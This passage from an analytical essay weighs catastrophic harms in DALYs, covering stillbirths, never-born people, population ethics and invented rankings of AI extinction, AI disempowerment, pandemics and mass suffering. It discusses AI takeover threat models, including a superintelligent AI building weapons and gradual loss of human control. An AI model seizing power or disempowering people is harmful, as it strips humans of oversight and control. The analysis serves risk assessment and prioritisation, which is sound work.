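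The Welfare Footprint Project estimates how many hours an animal spends in pain at each of four intensities, from "annoying" to "excruciating". It calculates that moving a hen from a conventional cage to a cage-free aviary spares it at least 275 hours of "disabling" pain, the second-highest level, over its laying life. The method keeps the hours at each intensity separate, so nobody has to decide how many annoying hours equal an excruciating one, but it also doesn't produce a single total to compare with human diseases.

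Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has tried to make animal and human welfare comparable by estimating each species' "welfare range", the distance between the best and worst experiences its members can have, as a fraction of the human range. Its median estimate for chickens is 0.332.

Suppose, for illustration, that a full welfare range corresponds to a disability weight of 1, and that a chicken raised for meat loses 30% of its range throughout a six-week life. About 75 billion chickens die for food each year, so their burden would be

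$$75 \text{ billion} \times \frac{42}{365} \times 0.3 \times 0.332 \approx 0.86 \text{ billion}$$

The estimate for chickens, in DALY-equivalents, is about 30% of the human total for 2023. But Rethink Priorities' 90% range for chickens runs from 0.002 to 0.869, which would put the estimate anywhere between about 5 million and 2.25 billion. The figures also assume that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experiences. For digital minds, researchers would have to make the same conversion without evidence from brains or evolutionary relatives.

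### Objections to giving suffering risks much weight

Many people think the worst of these outcomes are too improbable to plan for. Torture on a cosmic scale would use up resources, and few goals require it. The forecasts of AI takeover and extinction described earlier give no separate probability for extreme suffering, so there is little basis for calculating its expected burden. Advocates of planning for it can answer that the stakes make up for a low probability, but when both the probability and the number of victims are guesses, the estimate can take almost any value.

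This objection is strongest against scenarios that involve malice and weakest against those that involve indifference. Factory farming already exists, and it required neither malice nor exotic technology. Something similar could happen to digital minds only if they can suffer. If they cannot, the largest scenarios can mostly be ruled out, though humans and animals would still be at risk.

People who agree on the facts may still disagree about how bad such a future would be. On the total view, enough happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering, so a huge civilisation could contain enough suffering to count as an s-risk and still be very good. On suffering-focused views, happiness cannot make up for the worst suffering, or can do so only in enormous amounts. DALYs partly resemble suffering-focused views, because joy beyond good health never offsets anyone's illness. But they count every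 lost year of life as a harm, even a year the person would have spent in agony.

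## Future people who are never born

The GBD counts 86 DALYs, the most that any single health outcome can add, when a baby dies five minutes after birth, but none when a baby dies during labour. Public health researchers have objected to this rule for two decades, and their dispute helps with the harder question of whether a measure of harm should include people who were never conceived.

### The dispute over stillbirths

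Phillips and Millum (2015) argue in *Valuing Stillbirths* that the Global Burden of Disease study should count stillbirths after 28 weeks of pregnancy. If two fetuses of the same age suffer the same injuries during labour, but one is stillborn and the other lives for a few minutes, the first counts as 0 DALYs and the second as 86. Qureshi, Millum and colleagues (2015) note in *Stillbirth should be given greater priority on the global health agenda* that a baby born at 23 weeks who dies the same day is counted as a newborn death, while one who dies in labour at 41 weeks may not be counted.

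The rule can also make worse care look like progress. If a country cut its prenatal care, and babies who used to die just after birth died just before it instead, the country's measured burden would fall sharply. Apart from effects on the mother's health, a stillbirth scores the same as the birth of someone who lives healthily to old age.

Whether stillbirths are counted also affects which programmes look worth funding. In the late 1990s, clinics in Mwanza, Tanzania, tested pregnant women for syphilis and treated them with penicillin. Counting only the cases of low birth weight it prevented, the programme cost $92.56 per DALY averted. Including stillbirths lowered the cost to $8.88, which made the programme competitive with childhood vaccination. Preventing a stillbirth cost $318.37, and the original study, which used discounting and age weights, counted each one as 32.4 DALYs. For stillbirths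 alone, that is $9.83 per DALY, but it would be less than $4 if each stillbirth counted as 86 DALYs.

One estimate puts the worldwide loss from stillbirths in 2015 at 165 million DALYs, more than stroke caused in 2023. It assumes about 2.6 million stillbirths, so each counts for roughly 64 years. Counting 86 years for each would raise the total to about 224 million DALYs.

Phillips and Millum argue that when governments use DALYs to decide what to fund, the measure should include any harm that matters to the decision. They would still leave out voluntary abortions, because policymakers disagree about whether to prevent them. They accept that the rule can be defended when DALYs are used only to describe a population's health, since a fetus has not yet joined the population.

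Counting stillbirths does not require giving each one 86 years. Jamison and colleagues, in *Incorporating Deaths Near the Time of Birth* (2006), let a fetus acquire "life potential" gradually. In the version they used for their main estimates, a death before birth counts for a fraction

$$f(t) = 0.3\,(4t + 1)^{1.67}$$

of the full loss, where *t* is age in years and is negative before birth. The fraction is zero 13 weeks before the due date, about 9% halfway through those weeks, and 30% at birth. It then rises to 100% at age five. The choice of 30% is mostly guesswork. A committee on vaccine priorities had judged a death at 20 to be about twice as bad as an infant's death, while early studies by one of the chapter's authors suggested three or four times. Phillips and Millum also favour a gradual increase, but theirs starts at 28 weeks and can reach the full value at birth.

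### Why people never conceived are different

The reply about funding decisions does not extend to people who are never conceived, even though their absence could also matter to what governments should prevent, because Phillips and Millum base their case on harm to the fetus. They start at 28 weeks because a fetus may be able to feel pain by then, and they find it hard to see how death could harm one that has never felt anything. By that reasoning, a person who is never conceived loses nothing, because nobody exists to suffer the loss.

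Stillbirths are also easier to count than people who were never conceived. A stillbirth has a date, a place and usually a cause that doctors could look for, but there is no obvious limit to how many more people could have been conceived last year. If each of them counted as 86 lost years, contraception would look like one of the worst disasters in the world. One could avoid that result by counting only births that a catastrophe prevented and excluding those that people chose not to have, much as Phillips and Millum exclude voluntary abortions. But this would not show that anyone had been harmed.

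### Extinction without deaths

Leaving out people who are never born matters little in ordinary health statistics, because most diseases don't stop new generations from being born. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), which models how the risk of death affects people's patience, finds a similar difference between individual mortality and extinction risk. Having children can partly offset the effect of individual mortality on how much people value the future, but not the effect of extinction risk.

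If everyone on Earth became sterile tomorrow but otherwise stayed healthy, humanity would be extinct in little more than a century. Nobody would have died early, so years of life lost would not rise. Infertility has a disability weight of about 0.01, so applying it to all eight billion people, even babies, would add only 80 million DALYs a year, or about 3% of the global total for 2023.

Newborn deaths would stop within nine months. Jamison and colleagues estimated that 3.9 million newborns died in 2001, a loss of 335 million DALYs at 86 each. Fewer newborns die today, but even half as many deaths would come to 168 million DALYs a year, twice what infertility added. A burden table would therefore show the sterilisation of humanity as an improvement in world health, and the burden would reach zero when the last person died.

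The last generation would have a hard old age, with no younger people to grow food or staff hospitals. DALYs would count the resulting illness but not the end of humanity itself.

Economists have models that do register it. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, uses this one:

$$W = E\int_0^{\infty} e^{-\rho t}\, u(c_t)\, S_t \, dt$$

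Here *u*(*c*<sub>*t*</sub>) is the wellbeing people get from what they consume at time *t*, and ρ is the discount rate. *S*<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards, so extinction removes every later term from the sum. A war or a recession lowers consumption until the economy recovers.

The value of those terms depends heavily on the discount rate, ρ. If wellbeing stays constant, a rate of 5% makes the entire future worth only 20 undiscounted years, and one life today worth more than eight billion lives in 500 years. At that rate, the future's total value is almost the same whether humanity would have lasted another thousand years or another million.

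### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the death of 99%, but he thought the difference between 99% and 100% was much greater, because only the death of everyone would end human history.

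If the outcomes were measured in deaths, the majority would be right by a wide margin. In a world of eight billion people, the war that kills 99% causes 7.92 billion deaths, and killing the rest adds 80 million, about a hundredth as many.

If people who are never born count as much as people who die, the death of the last 1% becomes the greater loss once the survivors would have had more than 7.84 billion descendants. This leaves aside births lost while the population recovered. Jamison and colleagues put live births in 2001 at about 130 million. At that rate, 7.84 billion births would take only about 60 years.

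*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested how people compare these outcomes. It used 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible, and an unspecified catastrophe instead of nuclear war. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst then judged whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. The table shows the share who chose the second difference.

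| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| The victims become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors go on to a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

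The samples contained 1,251 British adults, 855 Americans, 196 students and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. As Parfit expected, most of the public disagreed with him. Most people in the last group agreed with him even without a reminder, though they may have joined the cause because they already held that view.

The sterilisation version comes closest to the childless extinction described above. It doubled the British share, but the American increase was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.059). Even when nobody dies, more than half of the people in both countries thought sterilising the first 80% of humanity made a greater difference than sterilising the remaining 20% and ending the species. Schubert and colleagues think people concentrate on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The reminder had a large effect in both countries,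 which supports the idea that people neglect the long-term consequences.

The last version is harder to interpret. Participants read about a future without war, crime or sadness, but they also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which the other versions did not mention. Some participants may have been thinking of that loss rather than of the happy lives that extinction would prevent.

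More recent surveys suggest that most people think extinction would be bad but don't treat it as the most urgent problem. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of two American samples and one Chinese sample. In each, between 66% and 70% said that extinction within a century would be bad, and between 21% and 27% said neither good nor bad. One of the American samples ranked preventing extinction sixth among eight priorities for society, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

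In the other American sample, the median respondent put the chance of extinction at 5% but said it would have to be 30% to become the top priority. In a separate experiment, Coleman and colleagues spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching participants to multiply probabilities by consequences, but the training had no effect on how participants ranked extinction against other problems.

### How many people the future could hold

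If people who are never born do count, the size of the loss depends on how many of them there would have been. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, expects at least 100 trillion even if humanity never leaves Earth. The estimate starts with how long humanity might last. Humans have existed for so long that the risk of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, and mammal species last between one and ten million years on average. Newberry settles on a million years, or 10,000 centuries. The United Nations projects a population of about 11 billion in 2100, and if that many people live in each century, the total is

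$$10{,}000 \times 11 \text{ billion} = 110 \text{ trillion}$$

which is about a thousand times the number of people who have ever lived.

The estimates are far larger if people expand into space. Newberry estimates about 10<sup>27</sup> lives if people settle the solar system and use all the Sun's light, and about 10<sup>45</sup> if they reach other galaxies. The overall estimate is around 10<sup>30</sup>, allowing for the chance that none of this happens. A sceptical reader who gives settling the solar system a 1 in 10,000 chance and rules out anything beyond it supposedly still gets 10<sup>28</sup>.

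These larger figures are unreliable. Newberry describes the report as a working draft that probably contains errors, and some of its figures are inconsistent. A 1 in 10,000 chance of 10<sup>27</sup> lives gives an expected 10<sup>23</sup> lives, and the few digital people this sceptic allows for add very little, so the figure of 10<sup>28</sup> is about 100,000 times too high. The overall estimate looks too low for its components, since even a one-in-a-billion chance of 10<sup>45</sup> lives would contribute 10<sup>36</sup>. The report also gives the lifespan of a galactic civilisation as 2.5 trillion years in one place and 50 trillion in another.

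None of these slips affects the estimate for an Earth-bound future, which depends instead on how long humanity survives. Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, calculate that humans have another 200,000 years if they last as long as a typical mammal species, which would mean 22 trillion people instead of 110 trillion. Human-made dangers could shorten that time much further. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in six. If extinction were that likely in every century, humanity would last about six more centuries on average, and about 66 billion people would live in that time, fewer than have lived already.

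Newberry replies that the average depends mostly on the best cases. A near-term disaster can subtract at most a million years from the estimate, whereas a civilisation that learned to protect itself might survive for hundreds of millions. A 1% chance of lasting a billion years adds ten million years to the average. The arithmetic is correct, but it makes the estimate depend on the chance of a very long and safe future, about which there is hardly any evidence. The estimate also assumes that people will have enough children to keep the population at 11 billion. Birth rates have fallen in most of the world, so a much smaller population is possible even without a catastrophe.

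Another objection is the doomsday argument. If 100 trillion people will live in total, a person picked at random has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being among the first 100 billion. Everyone alive today is roughly that early, which appears to be evidence that the total will be much smaller. Philosophers disagree about whether the argument works. On one rival assumption, a larger total also makes it more likely that any given person exists, which exactly cancels the effect.

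### Whether their absence is bad

Philosophers disagree about whether it is bad in itself that future people never live, however many there would have been. This question belongs to population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people exist. Universal sterility shows the disagreement most clearly. Suppose that grief and a hard old age reduce the lifetime wellbeing of each of the eight billion living people by 10 units, or 0.08 trillion units in total. Without the catastrophe, another 100 trillion people would have lived, each with a lifetime wellbeing of 30 units.

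| View | Loss to living people (trillions) | Loss from missing lives (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 0.08 | 3,000 |
| Person-affecting view | 0.08 | 0 |
| Critical-level view, level set at 20 | 0.08 | 1,000 |
| Critical-level view, level set at 40 | 0.08 | −1,000 |

**The total view** counts the missing lives in full, so they make up almost the entire loss. Extinction would be good on this view if most future lives were going to be miserable. Greaves notes that some writers also reach that conclusion because humans do so much harm to other animals. The best-known objection is what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that the total view prefers a vast population whose lives are barely worth living to a smaller one whose lives are much better. For example, a trillion people with 1 unit of wellbeing each have more in total than ten billion people with 80 each.

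**Person-affecting views** give no weight to the missing lives, so on these views universal sterility is bad only because of what it does to people now alive. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people value, such as research or political reform, would lose its point if nobody came after them, so the loss to the living may be larger than it looks. A violent extinction would also be terrible on these views, because it would kill eight billion people. Leigh's lecture for the Australian Treasury cites a model in which heavy spending on prevention is justified without giving any weight to future generations.

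Many people who hold such views also think that adding happy people to the world is neutral. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. In a separate study by Schubert and colleagues, 183 Americans rated their agreement that the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. Their average rating was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint of 4.

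The philosopher and economist John Broome showed that it is difficult to say exactly what "neutral" means here. For example, a couple could have a daughter, Ann. If her existence is neutral, a world where she has a wellbeing of 50 is exactly as good as a world without her, and so is a world where she has a wellbeing of 80. The two worlds with Ann would then be equally good, which is false, since she is better off in one of them and nobody is worse off.

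One way to avoid this problem is to say that a world with Ann is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as a world without her, because the two cannot be precisely compared. But this imprecision can also prevent us from judging plainly bad outcomes to be worse. With 100 trillion possible people, it can become so large that the 0.08 trillion units lost by the living no longer settle the comparison. One could not then say that universal sterility was worse than humanity's survival, which is surely not what people mean when they call extra births neutral.

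Most people who are neutral about creating happy lives still think it is bad to create miserable ones. If one in a million of the 100 trillion future people had a life not worth living, there would be 100 million such lives. On this view, no number of happy people could make up for them, so extinction might be the better outcome.

**Critical-level views** are a compromise. They subtract a fixed amount *c* from each person's wellbeing *w* before adding up:

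$$V = \sum_i (w_i - c)$$

An extra life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above *c*. If *c* is high enough, a vast population with lives barely worth living is no longer better than a small, very happy one. But adding someone whose life is worth living then makes the world worse if their wellbeing is below *c*. In the example, moving *c* from 20 to 40 turns an enormous loss into an enormous gain, and nobody has a good method for choosing between those levels. Anyone who included never-born people in a burden-based ranking would have to choose a level, and with numbers this large, that choice could determine where extinction ranked.

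### The non-identity problem

These disputes also bear on value lock-in and disempowerment. Plenty of people would live in those futures and could be harmed, but a lasting regime also changes which people are born. Everyone grew from a particular egg and sperm, and if their parents had conceived a month later, a different child would have been born. Greaves points out that even helping a stranger across the road can alter who exists in later generations. A world government would affect where people lived, whom they met and when they had children. After a century or two, there might be nobody alive who would have existed without it.

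A woman born 200 years after the takeover might be poor and have no say in how she lives, but still be glad to be alive. The regime would not have made her worse off, because without it she would never have existed. The same is true of everyone else in her generation, so on a strict person-affecting view, the regime has harmed none of them. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

A strict person-affecting view would leave out most of the harm of a permanent dictatorship. In the earlier example, the regime caused 20 million DALYs a year, or 20 billion over a thousand years, and people alive at the start bore 900 million of them. The view would count those 900 million, along with the losses of a few people conceived soon afterwards who would have existed with or without the regime, but would exclude nearly all of the other 95%.

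Like person-affecting views, DALYs leave out people who are never born, but they count the ill health of anyone who is born, whatever caused that person to exist. The Global Burden of Disease study compares each person's lifespan with a fixed life table, so a woman who dies at 60 loses the same number of years whether or not she would have existed under another government.

Philosophers have proposed several ways around the problem. Parfit suggested that if two possible futures would contain the same number of people, the one where people's lives go less well is worse, even if the people are different. Under this principle, a bad regime is worse than a good one. The principle does not apply to extinction, which changes how many people will live as well as who they are.

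Another approach holds that someone can be wronged without being made worse off. The woman might have a complaint against her rulers because they deny her rights that everyone should have, even though she owes her existence to their regime. Her life is tolerable, whereas the worst s-risks involve unbearable suffering. Most people who hold person-affecting views agree that creating lives of such suffering is bad, so the non-identity problem is less of an obstacle to condemning those risks.

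Neither reply works for a locked-in future that is pleasant and free but falls far short of what humanity could have achieved. Nobody in it suffers unbearably or lacks basic rights, and none of its people would have existed in the better future. One can call it worse only by comparing its people with others who will never be born.

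## How rankings change when these outcomes are ignored or counted as deaths

Anyone who ranks problems by expected burden has to decide how to count outcomes that kill few people. That choice alone can determine which problem ranks first, because leaving disempowerment out gives it a burden of zero, while treating it as equivalent to death makes it as bad as extinction.

### An invented ranking of five problems

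All the inputs in this example are invented round numbers. The world has 8.2 billion people, each with 50 years left to live, so an event that killed everyone would cost

$$8.2 \text{ billion} \times 50 = 410 \text{ billion DALYs}$$

Five problems compete for attention:

| Problem | Invented yearly probability | Invented effect | Expected burden (million DALYs a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | 0.01% | Everyone dies | 41 |
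| An existing disease | Certain | 30 million DALYs | 30 |
| A pandemic | 0.1% | 5% of people die | 20.5 |
| Mass human suffering | 0.001% | Everyone spends 50 years at the maximum disability weight | 4.1 |
| Disempowerment | 0.03% | Nobody dies or falls ill | 0 |

Disempowerment comes last even though it is three times as likely as AI extinction.

None of these burdens is large compared with real-world burdens. Hay and colleagues estimate that the burden of ischaemic heart disease is nearly five times the largest of them.

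*Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, ranks pandemics and conflicts among other causes of death. It uses death rates from 1900 to 2023 to estimate that epidemics and pandemics would kill 2.28 million people in an average year, given the population of 2021, which would put them sixth among the causes of death that year. A similar estimate of 3.83 million deaths would put conflicts fifth. The ranking can't include a chance of disempowerment because it counts only deaths.

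If each of those 2.28 million people lost 50 years, the burden would be 114 million DALYs, more than five times the figure for the invented pandemic. The order of the five problems is therefore useful for showing how rankings shift when only the treatment of non-fatal outcomes changes, not as a forecast.

### The weights at which disempowerment moves up

To give disempowerment a burden, one has to choose a death-equivalent weight, *w*. A weight of 0.1 means that ten years without power count as much as one year lost to death. If everyone lives under disempowerment for 50 years, its expected burden is

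$$0.0003 \times 410 \text{ billion} \times w = 123w \text{ million DALYs a year}$$

The break-even weight is the value of *w* at which disempowerment ties with another problem in the ranking. For the pandemic, this happens when 123*w* = 20.5, so the break-even weight is about 0.17. The same calculation gives 0.24 for the disease and 0.33 for AI extinction.

| Weight | Burden of disempowerment (millions) | Rank |
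|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5th |
| 0.1 | 12.3 | 4th |
| 0.2 | 24.6 | 3rd |
| 0.3 | 36.9 | 2nd |
| 0.4 | 49.2 | 1st |
| 1 | 123 | 1st |

Two people could agree on every probability and death toll and still disagree about whether disempowerment ranks first or fourth, only because one uses a weight of 0.35 and the other 0.15.

The break-even weight with AI extinction doesn't depend on how many people there are or how long they have left. Both outcomes affect everyone for the same 50 years, so those numbers cancel:

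$$w^* = \frac{p_{\text{extinction}}}{p_{\text{disempowerment}}} = \frac{0.01\%}{0.03\%} \approx 0.33$$

An error in either probability would therefore change the break-even weight, but an error in life expectancy would not. If disempowerment were half as likely, the break-even weight would double to 0.67. If it were less likely than extinction, it could not rank first at any weight up to 1. Christiano's 2023 estimates gave 20 percentage points to futures where most people die and 26 to ruined futures where most survive. Treating the first group as extinctions would put the break-even weight at about 0.77.

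The break-even weight is useful even to someone who has no exact value for *w*. To compare disempowerment with extinction in the invented table, they only have to decide whether a year without power is more or less than a third as bad as a lost year of life. They may be unable to decide even that, in which case the table has no settled ranking.

### Counting disempowerment as death

With a weight of 1, disempowerment ranks first at 123 million DALYs, three times the burden of AI extinction. Few people would say outright that a healthy year under AI rule is as bad as no life at all, but it is easy to use that weight by accident. For example, someone might add the two probabilities to get a 0.04% chance of "extinction or disempowerment", then multiply by 410 billion DALYs to get 164 million, four times the burden of extinction alone. Reports that presented the merged survey answers as the chance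 that AI would wipe out humanity encouraged the same mistake.

Philosophers sometimes merge the two outcomes on purpose. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, compares two ways of improving the long-term future. "Surviving" means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing" means making the future better if humanity does survive. Both extinction and permanent disempowerment count as failures to survive. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) treats the expected value of the future as approximately the product of the two:

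$$\text{value} \approx S \times F$$

In the model, *S* is the probability of survival and *F* is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the best feasible value. MacAskill illustrates it with an *S* of 80% and an *F* of 10%. Removing every threat to survival would raise *S* to 100%, a gain of 0.2 × 10% = 2% of the best feasible value. Raising *F* to 100% without changing *S* would gain 0.8 × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 10% to only 12.5% would do as much good as removing every threat to survival.

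This ranking depends heavily on its inputs. The ratio is 361 if the chance of survival is 95% and the future is worth 5%, and 9,801 if those figures are 99% and 1%.

The ratio of 36 in MacAskill's illustration also depends on treating disempowered futures as nearly worthless. If disempowerment accounts for 15 of the 20 percentage points of risk, and a disempowered future is half as good as the average future in which humanity survives, preventing both outcomes would gain 5% × 10% + 15% × 5%, or 1.25% of the best feasible value instead of 2%. If the possible gain from flourishing stayed at 72%, the ratio would rise to about 58.

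MacAskill may be right to put disempowerment so close to extinction, because AI systems that cared about nothing worthwhile could waste almost all the value the future might have had, even if they looked after the people already alive. That judgement is about the value of the whole future, so it is no reason to count a comfortable year of a disempowered person's life as a year lost to death.

### A count that covers 500 years

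So far, the invented ranking has counted only the 50 years that living people have left. If the population stayed at 8.2 billion for 500 years, people would live a total of 4.1 trillion years, ten times the 50-year total. Whether using the longer period changes the order depends on whose lives are counted.

| Whose years count | AI extinction (millions) | Disempowerment (millions) | Break-even weight |
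|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 41 | 123*w* | 0.33 |
| Everyone in the next 500 years, including people whom extinction prevents from being born | 410 | 1,230*w* | 0.33 |
| Only people who come to exist | 41 | 1,230*w* | 0.03 |

If never-born people count, both burdens grow tenfold and the break-even weight stays the same. Both also grow relative to the burdens of ordinary diseases, because preventing one year's cases of a disease doesn't protect people for the next 500 years. The burden of AI extinction goes from about a third larger than that of the existing disease to almost 14 times as large. The pandemic's burden stays at 20.5 million if the population recovers quickly, but it would also grow tenfold, to 205 million, if there were 5% fewer people for the whole 500 years.

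If only people who come to exist count, extinction deprives the living of their remaining years and harms nobody else, while disempowerment harms every generation for 500 years. A weight of just over 0.03 is then enough to rank disempowerment above extinction.

DALYs summed over many years follow this last rule. A strict person-affecting view would stay close to the first row instead, because of the non-identity problem.

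A ranking could mix the rules by accident. An epidemiologist might estimate the years of life that extinction would take from living people, while a political scientist estimates the harm of a dictatorship over 500 years. With a weight of 0.1, disempowerment scores 12.3 million and extinction 41 million if both estimates count only living people, or 123 million and 410 million if both count everyone over 500 years. Extinction ranks first under either rule. But a table that combined the two experts' estimates would compare 41 million for extinction with 123 million for disempowerment, and would rank disempowerment first.

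Mixing the rules the other way moves extinction up the ranking. If a table counts 500 years of never-born people for extinction but only living people for disempowerment, the figures are 410 million and 123*w* million. Disempowerment would rank first only if *w* were more than 3.3. Anyone who saw either table without its notes might mistake the effect of counting different people in different rows for a finding about AI.

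### Raising the ceiling on suffering

Mass human suffering has a burden of 4.1 million DALYs in the original table because a year of it cannot count for more than a year lost to death. Without that ceiling, one could use a disability weight of 1.5, close to what the worst state in the new British value set implies. The burden would then be

$$4.1 \text{ million} \times 1.5 = 6.15 \text{ million DALYs a year}$$

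This is still far below the pandemic. Mass suffering would need a weight of 5 to equal the pandemic and 10 to equal AI extinction. The ceiling therefore affects the ranking only for someone who thinks a year of extreme suffering is several times as bad as losing a year of life.

Including digital minds makes a much bigger difference. If the same event also put a trillion of them in the same state for 50 years, they would add

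$$0.00001 \times 1 \text{ trillion} \times 50 \times 1.5 = 750 \text{ million DALYs a year}$$

The problem with the smallest nonzero burden would move to the top of the ranking, with more than 18 times the burden of AI extinction. About 46 billion such minds would be enough to rank it above extinction.

The calculation assumes that these minds can suffer. If the chance of that were only 1%, their expected burden would be 7.5 million DALYs, and mass suffering would drop back below the pandemic. With a trillion minds, mass suffering would rank above AI extinction once the chance reached about 5%. A small disagreement about consciousness could therefore determine the ranking. The usual DALY table counts only humans, which has the same effect on the total as being certain that digital minds cannot suffer.

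### When the sign changes

Leaving out an outcome can make a catastrophe look beneficial. Suppose disempowerment came with the AI medicine from the earlier example, which halved the world's disease burden, and the benefit lasted 50 years. If the loss of power were ignored, disempowerment's expected burden in the invented table would be −21 million DALYs a year. Giving the loss of power a weight *w* changes this to (123*w* − 21) million. The weight would have to exceed 0.17 for disempowerment to count as a net harm, and 0.50 for it to rank above AI extinction.

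Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows how strongly a count of life-years can favour a risky technology. His simplest model compares never launching superintelligence with launching it at once. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years or so on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

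$$(1 - x) \times 1{,}400 > 40$$

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The threshold is so high because superintelligence could extend life by so much. If it gave people only 20 extra years, launching it would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below a third. The Global Burden of Disease study's 2010 life table gives a person in their early thirties 54 more years, and a count limited to those years would lower the threshold to about 26%. DALYs measure early deaths against that table, so they cannot count centuries of life beyond it.

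Bostrom compares launching the AI to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since everyone now alive will otherwise die within decades. He then considers delaying the launch to give researchers time to make the AI safer. Unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly, the best delay is usually less than ten years. Very fast progress on safety favours a short wait because the danger soon falls, but so does very slow progress, because waiting achieves little. Discounting future years at 3% a year makes longer waits look better, since the centuries of life at stake then count for less.

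His results concern people who already exist, and he deliberately sets aside future generations and digital minds with moral status. The simple model also omits disempowerment, because a launch either kills everyone or succeeds. An AI that took permanent control and kept people healthy for 1,400 years would count as a complete success in that model.

Adding disempowerment would hardly change the answer. Even if it had a weight of 1, the same as death, launching would increase the total as long as the combined probability of extinction and disempowerment was below 97%, because people would live so long in the remaining cases.

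Including future generations could reverse this result. If the population stays the same size whether people live for 80 years or 1,400, longer lives mean fewer births, and the total number of years lived doesn't change. Extinction would remove all of those years, so if we count only years lived, even a small risk of extinction would make launching do more harm than good. Bostrom notes that in his 2003 work, which included future generations, he found that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made an existential catastrophe less likely.

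In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic called the result a "technically correct QALY calculation" that assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The critic expected people to quote it as a general argument for speeding up AI. Other objections concerned things living people want besides long lives, such as for their children to live well or for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he did not endorse this perspective as the whole of ethics, but thought it worth working out what one part of a larger view implies. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it would not justify using the 97% threshold to decide whether to build superintelligence.

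### How money could go to the wrong AI research

A calculation can ignore every non-fatal outcome and still make AI a very high priority. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts with what people are willing to pay to reduce their own risk of death. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. If the danger is spread over 20 years, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of Jones's model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, calls the case for much greater investment seemingly incontrovertible, though she notes that Jones does not say who would do the spending.

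One might conclude that ignoring disempowerment does no harm, since AI gets plenty of money anyway. In the invented ranking, AI extinction is already first when disempowerment counts for nothing. But someone then has to divide the AI budget. If they do so in proportion to expected burden, and mass suffering is also an AI risk, the shares are:

| Weight for disempowerment | Total AI burden (millions) | Extinction | Disempowerment | Mass suffering |
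|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| One third | 86 | 48% | 48% | 5% |
| 1 | 168 | 24% | 73% | 2% |

AI ranks ahead of the disease and the pandemic on the total at every weight. But disempowerment's share of the AI budget ranges from zero to nearly three-quarters across those weights, which the overall ranking doesn't show.

Existing safety work leans towards the more lethal risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces six kinds of risk from their causes to their harms. In its example of sudden loss of control, a superintelligent AI builds biological weapons and drones, and humans go extinct. In its example of gradual loss of control, AI displaces human workers and "Humans lose autonomy". According to Chin, the leading AI companies typically base their tests of dangerous capabilities on the risks of weapons of mass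 destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control, but not on gradual loss of control.

A death count would direct the effort in roughly this way, but companies probably chose those tests for other reasons. A company can check whether its model gives useful advice on making a pathogen. Gradual loss of control depends on how many employers and governments adopt AI, which no test of a single model could measure. Chin also points out that people want most of the capabilities behind it, so most precautions have to come later, as society adopts the technology. The list also includes cyberattacks, even though they may not kill anyone directly.

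Labelling all sudden losses of control as extinction risks can also hide disempowerment. Chin compares this risk to the 1973 military coup in Chile. The dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years and reportedly killed thousands of people and tortured tens of thousands. Most Chileans survived it, and the country eventually returned to elected government. An AI takeover that most people survived, but that never ended, would belong in the disempowerment row of the invented table, although people would probably have assessed it as an extinction risk.

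The misallocation would be smaller if the same research reduced both risks. Methods that stopped AI systems from seizing power would prevent both lethal takeovers and takeovers that spared people. They would do less to prevent gradual takeovers, in which people hand over control themselves, and nothing to stop a president or company executive from using obedient AI to stage a coup.

Some research might reduce deaths while doing more harm than good. In another invented example, researchers find a way to make AI obey whoever controls it. This lowers the yearly probability of AI extinction from 0.01% to 0.008% and saves 8.2 million expected DALYs. But it also makes coups easier and raises the probability of disempowerment from 0.03% to 0.04%, which adds 41*w* million. The research does more harm than good if *w* is above 0.2. A ranking based on deaths would include only the 8.2 million DALYs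 saved, so the research would appear worth funding.

### A large burden may be hard to reduce

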